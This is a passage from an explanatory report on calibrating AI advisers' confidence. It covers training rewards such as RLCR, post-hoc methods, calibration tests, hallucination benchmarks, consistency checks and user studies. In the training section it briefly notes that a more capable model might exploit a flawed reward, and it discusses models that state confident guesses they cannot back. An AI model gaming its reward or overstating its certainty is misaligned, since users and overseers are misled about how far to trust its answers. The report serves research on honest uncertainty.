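The theorem applies to a model of any size, because the derivation uses only the chance of being right and the stated confidence. It describes the behaviour that maximises the reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. It also doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence will be useful, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would get the most reward by always stating its average accuracy.

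The experiments are good evidence that the ordinary reward leaves models overconfident and that a different reward can correct much of this. Damani and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a model from another developer. The experiments are weak evidence about how well calibrated a frontier model would be after the same training, because frontier models are much larger and learn from far more kinds of task. Damani and colleagues expect more varied training data to help with unfamiliar questions, but they trained on only one dataset at a time.

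Results from a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, don't show a simple trend. RLCR reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than with Qwen2.5-7B, but its ECE on unfamiliar datasets was slightly better, at 0.17. A more capable model might also be better at exploiting a flawed reward. Developers of frontier models could settle much of this by publishing calibration results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that they have mostly stopped doing so.

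RLCR also depends on the grader, because it trains the model to state the probability that the grader will mark its answer right. If the grader uses specialists' opinions, the model learns to state how likely the specialists are to agree with it, even where they share a mistake. RLCR can't train on questions with no checkable answer, such as whether someone should change careers.

### Estimating confidence after training

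Retraining a large model is expensive, and a company that builds an adviser on another company's model usually can't do it. Several cheaper methods estimate confidence without changing the answers.

Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised in 2017, shrinks or stretches all of a model's confidence levels with one formula. For a single stated probability, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, the temperature. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81%, and 80% becomes 67%. The developer chooses the T that gives the best score on a set of questions with known answers. Platt scaling is similar but also adds a constant before converting back to a probability.

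These methods require almost no compute, but they don't change how the answers rank by confidence, so they can't improve AUROC. They could have given the ordinary HotpotQA model the right average confidence, but they wouldn't have helped users identify which of its answers to doubt. A temperature that suits one kind of question may be wrong for another.

A developer can instead train a classifier, a separate model that reads the question and the answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiments was as large as the adviser, so each answer required running two large models. A probe takes much less computation. It is a linear formula that estimates confidence from the adviser's internal activations, the numbers the adviser computes while processing the text, so the developer needs access to them. Developers can also estimate confidence from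 the probability the adviser assigned to the words of its answer.

Here is how these methods compared with RLCR, and with the abstention training described below, on the models trained on HotpotQA.

| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar data | AUROC, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model's stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
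| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Abstention training | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The probability of the answer's words had the best AUROC on HotpotQA but a very poor ECE. The model had usually reached its answer during its reasoning, so it gave those words a very high probability when it wrote the answer down. Temperature scaling might have made this a good measure for HotpotQA. But on mathematics its AUROC was only 0.52, so rescaling wouldn't have helped.

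A classifier can be better than RLCR when the adviser handles only one kind of case. On mathematics, Damani and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a similar advantage on mathematics, 0.72 against 0.58, but the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.51 on unfamiliar tasks. A classifier would therefore be a reasonable choice for an adviser that reads hospital scans, as long as the scans stay similar, but a poor choice for a general chatbot.

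Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. This would have given low confidence on the question about Kalai's dissertation, since the chatbot gave a different title each time. But ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and a model that repeats the same mistake will get a high confidence score. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, note that more refined measures of agreement rank answers well but still need rescaling before anyone can read them as probabilities.

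### Training the model to abstain

A developer can also train a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t. Kalai and colleagues propose a scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining, so the model scores better on average if it abstains when its chance of being right is lower.

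Training with one threshold suits an adviser with one clear use, where the developer knows how much harm a mistake would do. It's less suitable when users face different risks. Someone settling a bet might want an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while someone checking a drug dose would not. Both users learn only whether the adviser's chance of being right is above the threshold.

Damani and colleagues tested a reward scheme that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The resulting model was as accurate as RLCR on HotpotQA but had an ECE of 0.31. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had to tell the model never to abstain and then ask for confidence levels it had never learned to give. They suggest that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions stops attempting them and so misses the chance to improve.

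Tan and colleagues show that abstention rewards and confidence rewards are closely related. Suppose a model takes the abstention test at every threshold t from 0 to 1, and answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns a total of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², which are exactly the RLCR rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, with more weight on the low ones, and lets each user decide how much confidence is enough.

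### Improvements since RLCR

Several papers from 2026 report improvements on RLCR. They use different models and test questions, so RLCR's scores vary between papers, and only comparisons within a paper are reliable.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration training makes a model less accurate. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss, but Ma and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR solved 33% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while one trained with the ordinary reward solved 40%. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training because, when a model is overconfident, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence, while the calibration penalty pushes confidence down. This is compatible with the RLCR theorem, which describes the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it.

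The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about two of them. Across five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5%. That is about one point below the ordinary model when it also had to state its confidence (57.4%) and about four points below when it didn't (60.4%).

Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by using separate rewards. The reasoning and answer earn a reward for being right, and the stated confidence earns one for being calibrated. Their model scored 60.8% on the five benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.13. Tan and colleagues object that the confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It rewards the model for stating a confidence close to a target, which combines the model's success rate on the question with whether this particular attempt was right.

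If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. The reward uses the plain distance from the target, so a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would do best by always stating 0.85, the more common target. With the squared distance, it would do best by always stating the average target, 0.70.

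Models also rarely try low confidence levels, so they never learn when those would be rewarded. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. After RLCR, one of them still stated nearly the same confidence on an easy mathematics test as on a much harder one. The paper proposes CalibSFT, a training stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question, gives each response a target like the one above, and trains the model on equal numbers of responses at every level of confidence. The model learns to state low confidence in its wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning. Adding this stage to RLCR reduced ECE on unfamiliar data from 0.31 to 0.18 but raised AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.71.

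In RL-ARC, Lee and Lee have the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two differ. When the answer is wrong, the penalty grows with the model's confidence in its reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and accuracy was about one point higher.

The gain is of limited use because AUROC stayed at 0.54. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but still hardly helped to identify its mistakes. The extra penalties also encourage the model to understate its confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest reward when the model states about 63%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering confidence on all answers, which helps whenever a model is overconfident. The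 results were better on Qwen3-8B, where AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 and ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

Jenane and colleagues sample several answers to each training question, measure how much the answers differ in meaning, and use Platt scaling to turn that measure into a probability of error. They then reward the model for stating a value close to this probability. The repeated sampling happens only during training, so the finished adviser needs to generate only one response per question.

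On factual questions, this reduced ECE to 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the Brier penalty with its answers held fixed. On school mathematics, which neither model had trained on, ECE was 0.03 and 0.33 respectively. AUROC was about the same for both methods. The result is impressive but comes from one small model and one unfamiliar dataset. The target also depends only on the question, not on the particular answer, so it can't teach the model to recognise an unusually bad answer to an easy question.

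All of these methods attach confidence to a single answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient who is coughing up blood and has a fever, the model gave tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average Brier penalty.

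On a set of medical cases that can each have several acceptable diagnoses, 77% of the diagnoses in the model's lists were correct. Sampling three answers from an RLCR model gave 65%, with many repeats, and used more than twice as much text. But the first diagnosis listed was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer. The reward gives no extra credit for putting the best answer first, so this training would help a doctor who reads the whole list, but RLCR would be better for one who reads only the first diagnosis.

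## Testing calibration before release

Once an adviser can state its confidence, the developer has to test whether that confidence is right. The test requires the adviser's confidence in each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most existing benchmarks already provide both, so developers could report calibration on them immediately.

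### Running the test

The test cases should resemble the ones users will bring. An adviser for family doctors should be tested on patients who visit family doctors, with common complaints appearing as often as they do in practice, rather than on a teaching hospital's collection of unusual scans. The developer should set these cases aside before training and shouldn't use them to choose a temperature, because an adviser tuned on its own test cases will look better calibrated than it is.

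The developer should also test the exact version that users will get, with the same instructions and tools. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its model Astra, then changed the figure on launch day. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the particular run.

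For each case, the developer records the adviser's answer and confidence, then looks up the outcome. The developer also needs to decide in advance how to score refusals, because leaving them out makes an adviser that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions with four options and counted each refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence.

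Next, the developer compares the adviser's confidence with its accuracy in each band of confidence. These comparisons are useful alongside the overall expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't show whether the adviser is overconfident or underconfident, or at what levels of confidence. Finally, the developer repeats the comparison for each subgroup of cases and for cases unlike those the adviser was built for.

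### How many answers each band needs

Suppose an adviser claims 95% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, so that users see twice as many errors as they expect. The number of answers needed to detect this is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 185

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the problem. An adviser that was right 95% of the time, as it claimed, would make about 9 errors in 185 answers, and one that was right 90% of the time would make about 18. With many fewer answers, luck could easily account for the difference.

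If an adviser states 95% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, detecting the gap takes 185 answers, all in the 95% confidence band. If the adviser states that confidence in only one case out of ten, the developer needs about 1,850 cases, and checking five specialties separately takes about 9,250. If the true accuracy were 94%, detecting the gap would take about 3,900 answers in the band.

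An adviser can pass the test even if its stated confidence is wrong. If it gets 176 of the 185 answers right, almost exactly as claimed, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. Testing many bands and subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated adviser has a 64% chance of failing at least one, so a developer should confirm any surprising failure on new cases.

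### Subgroups and unfamiliar cases

Suppose an adviser covers two medical specialties with equal numbers of cases and states 80% confidence in every answer. It is right 90% of the time in one specialty and 70% in the other. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, but within each specialty the ECE is 0.10. Doctors in the first specialty will check or reject advice that deserves more trust. Doctors in the second will get 30 wrong answers in every 100 when they expect 20.

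An adviser is multicalibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medical questions as an example of a group. For a medical adviser, the list might include each specialty, each hospital and patients over 75. The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) distinguishes this approach from methods that search for problem groups automatically. Those methods are useful when the developer doesn't know where the adviser is weak.

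Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If three-quarters of the cases came from the weaker specialty, the adviser above would be right only 75% of the time and would be overconfident overall, although nothing about it had changed. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence function together with a set of cases. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the cases.

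Unfamiliar cases need their own test because good results on familiar ones often don't carry over, as with the models trained with calibration rewards (RLCR). In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the calibration method had a low ECE on the kind of data used to fit it, but did worse than the model's raw word probabilities on a different kind of mathematics problem. In *CALIBER* (2026), a model trained on mathematics also became better calibrated on science and trivia questions, but substantial errors remained.

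A developer can't test an adviser on every unfamiliar case, but can test it on some that users are likely to bring, such as questions in another language, scans from another manufacturer's machine or diseases missing from the training data. If the adviser is badly overconfident on these cases, the developer can restrict its use for them or have it withhold its confidence estimates.

### Do leading models know what they don't know?

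The company Artificial Analysis runs a large public test of whether language models decline to answer when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each had a short, exact answer, such as the energy content of a type of coal. Models answered without search. They were instructed to answer only if confident and were told that abstaining was better than being wrong. Another model marked each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

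The test's hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong, which can be very different because the formula leaves out correct answers.

A separate net score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, out of the 21% it did not get right, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%.

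The table compares Fable with three older models from the original test. Some of the table's figures are calculated from the published ones using the same arithmetic, and the last column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
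| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four because it usually abstained when it didn't have the right answer. But it had the right answer so rarely that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable's hallucination rate was more than twice as high, but its answers were far more likely to be right.

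Even a perfectly calibrated model can have the worst possible hallucination rate. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and estimates that chance correctly. The net score rewards a right answer as much as it penalizes a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The model therefore answers everything and scores 60, but its hallucination rate is 100% because every failure is a wrong answer rather than an abstention. Abstaining from every question would reduce the rate to zero but make the model useless.

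The rate is more informative when two models have similar accuracy. On SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on just 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini avoided most of those errors by abstaining on 52% and got 26% wrong.

Leading models have improved unevenly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The lowest rate on the newer test was 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, although the next lowest was 8%, for the tiny LFM3-1.7B. Some current models therefore almost never guess when they lack the answer, but the most accurate one still guesses more than half the time. Some of this variation may come from models using different confidence thresholds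 for answering, since the instructions don't specify one.

AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answered, so it can't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In ConfidenceBench, models state their confidence as a percentage. Its 200 questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models, all from early 2026 or before, did worse than that.

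ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wasn't the best calibrated. But its Brier score was 0.103, the same to three decimals as that of the supposed winner, Claude Opus 4.6, and Brier scores reward accuracy as well as calibration. A comparison with their one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and could search the internet, is more revealing. The volunteer was right on only 70.5% of the questions, against 82.7% for Gemini, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. Stating their own average accuracy on every question would have earned the volunteer 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. One volunteer is very thin evidence about people, but it does show how a high accuracy can hide mediocre confidence.

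### When nobody can check the answers

All of these tests require someone to know the right answers, which becomes harder to arrange as advisers become more accurate than the available experts. An adviser that is well calibrated on questions experts can check may not be well calibrated on questions they can't.

A developer can test calibration by recording the adviser's forecasts of future events and scoring them once the outcomes are known. This avoids the risk that the adviser has already seen the answers, an advantage that *Foresight Arena* (2026) stresses. But 185 forecasts about one election are far less informative than 185 about unrelated events, because a single surprise can make most of them wrong. Waiting for outcomes is also impractical for long-range advice, and good calibration on forecasts for the next month is only weak evidence of good calibration for the next decade.

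In mathematics and parts of software engineering, an adviser can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can check every step. A developer could ask the adviser how likely each of several hundred claims is to be true, have it try to prove or disprove them, and compare its stated probabilities with the results. This works even if no person can follow the proofs, provided someone confirms that each formal claim matches the intended question. Claims that the adviser can neither prove nor disprove remain unscored. These are probably the hardest ones, so good calibration on the scored claims may not extend to them.

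### Consistency tests

For other questions, a developer can check whether the adviser's answers are consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%. If an adviser gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of not winning, the developer can tell without knowing who will win that at least one answer is at least 10 points away from the true probability.

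Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board makes no difference to who should win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, however, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Searching for bad cases found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. A model that rarely fails on ordinary cases can therefore still make serious mistakes that a beginner could recognise.

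Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts for consistency. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 1, were seriously inconsistent in 11% of cases. In 59% of cases, its forecasts seriously violated Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A).

The harder checks also seem to be better guides to accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared violations of ten checks with the Brier scores of several forecasters built on 2024 models. One check required the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. Violations of this check had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations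 were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

Current frontier models pass most simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore tested whether seven of them followed the law of total probability when a relevant fact was hidden:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Suppose a news source has a 60% chance of being careful. Its report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. The report's overall chance of being true must be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Potash asked each model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but much larger for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

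Potash also reworded some questions to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but many of Gemini's persisted across rewordings.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines many consistency checks into one measure by treating a model's probabilities as betting prices. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two together. With bets that pay $1, someone could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 cents, sell the combined bet for 81.67 cents, and make 3.34 cents whatever the stock did. Across 15 models, such guaranteed profits varied about a hundredfold. Irrelevant details in the question could increase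 them tenfold, so developers should include the kinds of irrelevant details that real users do when they test consistency.

### Why a consistent adviser can still be wrong

An inconsistency proves that the adviser has made a mistake, but its answers can be consistent and still wrong. As Paleka and colleagues note, an adviser that gives every event a 50% chance always satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are consistent because they could all come true together, even though they won't. An adviser that learned a false medical theory could be just as consistent.

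Potash's questions had exact right answers, so he could compare consistency with accuracy. When a model's direct and implied answers nearly agreed, its direct answer was still wrong by an average equivalent to 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%, depending on the model. When the two answers clearly disagreed, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large. Consistency tests are therefore good for finding answers that need checking, but they can't replace a calibration test for the answers that pass.

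Making an adviser more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks, the forecasts did better on those checks but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Training a model to forecast can also make it less consistent in some ways. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast real events reduced its violations of most consistency rules, but its violations of the rule about opposites rose by 46% on one measure.

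*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts by GPT-5.1, using questions that were settled later. Moving the forecasts to the nearest fully consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them also removed every inconsistency, but made the Brier score 4% worse. The best method, which trained a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, improved the score by 9.3% even though it left some inconsistencies in place.

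## Showing confidence so that users read it correctly

A calibrated adviser helps users judge its answers only if users understand the confidence it shows. The developer can show confidence as a number ("85%"), as a label ("high confidence") or in the wording of the answer ("I'm fairly sure that..."). Users may misread any of these. A chatbot's prose also affects how much users believe its answers, even when it doesn't mention confidence.

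### What users think a percentage means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI at least weekly and showed them several designs for displaying confidence. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview.

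These interpretations lead to different behaviour. Someone who reads 85% as a probability will expect 3 wrong answers in 20, while someone who thinks the AI has verified its answer will expect almost none. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each reading is, but they show that a bare percentage is ambiguous. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the score represents. For example, a display could include the sentence "About 17 in 20 answers like this one are right", although their experiment didn't test this wording.

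### Numbers, labels and phrases

In that experiment, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's correct or incorrect answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots also showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a prominent speech bubble or a sentence in the answer. The confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

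People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. This difference is tiny, given that the percentages implied the high-confidence answers were almost three times as likely to be right. Showing confidence as a label rather than a percentage made no significant difference to these ratings. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it used a label, but this doesn't show that labels are better, since half of the answers they judged were wrong.

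A rating of one screenshot is weak evidence about what people do when they make decisions. The experiment below on miscalibrated confidence found much larger effects on whether people followed advice. Still, the screenshot ratings give developers little reason to expect that changing the format alone will help much.

Percentages have an advantage over labels because users can apply their own standard to them. Like a single threshold for abstaining, a "high confidence" label that covers everything above 80% doesn't distinguish an answer with a 1% chance of being wrong from one with a 19% chance. People can also disagree about what counts as high. Some earlier studies treated 75% as high confidence and others treated it as medium.

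Another problem is that language models and people use phrases such as "likely" and "possible" differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used earlier psychology research to find the probabilities that people attach to 115 of these phrases, for example 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 express uncertainty in words, and converted those words into the probabilities that a typical person would take them to mean.

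In seven of eight combinations of model and test, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance, so the usual meanings of the words would have misled readers about which answers to doubt. The models often used "possible" at a much higher level of confidence than people mean by that word.

Duan and colleagues therefore calculate a separate value for each phrase and each model, based on how often answers containing the phrase are right. This helps a developer recover a model's confidence from its text, but users don't have these values and will read "possible" in the usual way. For users, it would make more sense for the developer to estimate the adviser's confidence first, then have it use a phrase that people associate with that probability. Individuals vary a lot in how they read such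 phrases, so showing the number as well would be safer.

The developer must also decide whether to attach confidence to the whole answer or to parts of it. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to highlight the parts that most needed checking. However, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking it on relations within the answer made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they used the marks as a substitute for checking. Confidence for the whole answer had neither effect, but it made people less sure of their own final answers.

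### What readers infer from fluent explanations

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations. The researchers also compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia. People who read the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, so the explanations conveyed very little about which answers to doubt.

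People probably overestimated the models' accuracy more in this study than they would in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect better. That expectation doesn't explain the difference in AUROC, which depends on how people rank the answers and not on their average estimate.

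A second experiment varied the confidence stated in each explanation (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the explanation's length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

People's confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. The extra text didn't help them spot errors. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer explanations may therefore make users trust an adviser more without helping them decide when to trust it.

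Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may encourage this, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. It may also happen because a model that has given an answer then produces text that supports it, much as people often justify a choice after making it.

To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. For these responses, participants' estimates of the model's chance of being right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

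Participants had no better source of answers than the model. Those working with GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, and the model answered 52% correctly. When participants rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the user can act on that knowledge, for example by looking up the answer, ordering a test or asking a colleague.

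### When confidence matches correctness

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether an adviser's answers are right when its confidence is high. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone and rated their confidence. They then saw an adviser's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change both their answer and their rating.

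The adviser was a script that answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly. It was much more accurate than its users, as people working alone in a pilot study solved about 26%. On eight puzzles it stated high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it did the opposite, and on the other five it stated medium confidence.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where confidence matched correctness (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), and by only 2 points where it did not (0 to 4). With mismatched labels, participants accepted more wrong advice and rejected more right advice. On the study's odds-based indices, which the next section explains, the tendency to accept wrong advice was about three times as high as with matching labels, and the tendency to reject right advice was almost twelve times as high.

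The matching labels, which the study calls "calibrated", are better described as perfectly discriminating between right and wrong answers. A calibrated adviser that states 80% confidence is wrong one time in five, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated under this study's definition. On the eight matching puzzles, every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, which gives an AUROC of 1, while on the seven mismatched puzzles the AUROC was 0. A real adviser, with an AUROC of perhaps 0.7 or 0.8, would fall between these extremes, so developers shouldn't expect to gain 18 points by fixing its calibration. A meta-analysis covered in a later section found that showing confidence made no significant difference on average.

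The design also makes the exact size of the effect uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the matching and mismatched labels appeared on different puzzles. Some of the difference could therefore come from puzzle difficulty, practice, or how often the adviser happened to be right in each group. The first three puzzles had no wrong or mismatched advice, which may have encouraged participants to trust the labels later.

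Each participant saw both kinds of label mixed together, rather than working with a consistently good or bad adviser, so the labels as a whole contained almost no information about which answers were right. Participants followed them anyway, which is strong evidence that confidence labels influence people even when they shouldn't.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. They gave high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, but their ratings for matching and mismatched labels were close, at 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have an incentive to make the adviser sound certain, and would learn little about whether the certainty was justified.

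### Whether users notice miscalibration

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that their participants may have sensed when the labels were wrong, because they rated matching labels slightly higher. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people directly and found that most did not notice.

Participants identified which of three American cities appeared in a photograph. People without help were right 65% of the time. Participants answered first, saw an adviser's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then answered again. The adviser was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the adviser was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then judged 30 more photographs.

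A second experiment repeated this with new participants, who were warned about the adviser's calibration and learned the right answers during practice. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Average confidence shown | Adoption rate | Rise in accuracy | Noticed miscalibration | Rise with warning and feedback | Noticed with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% | 7.0 points | 76% |
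| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points | – |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% | 8.0 points | 74% |

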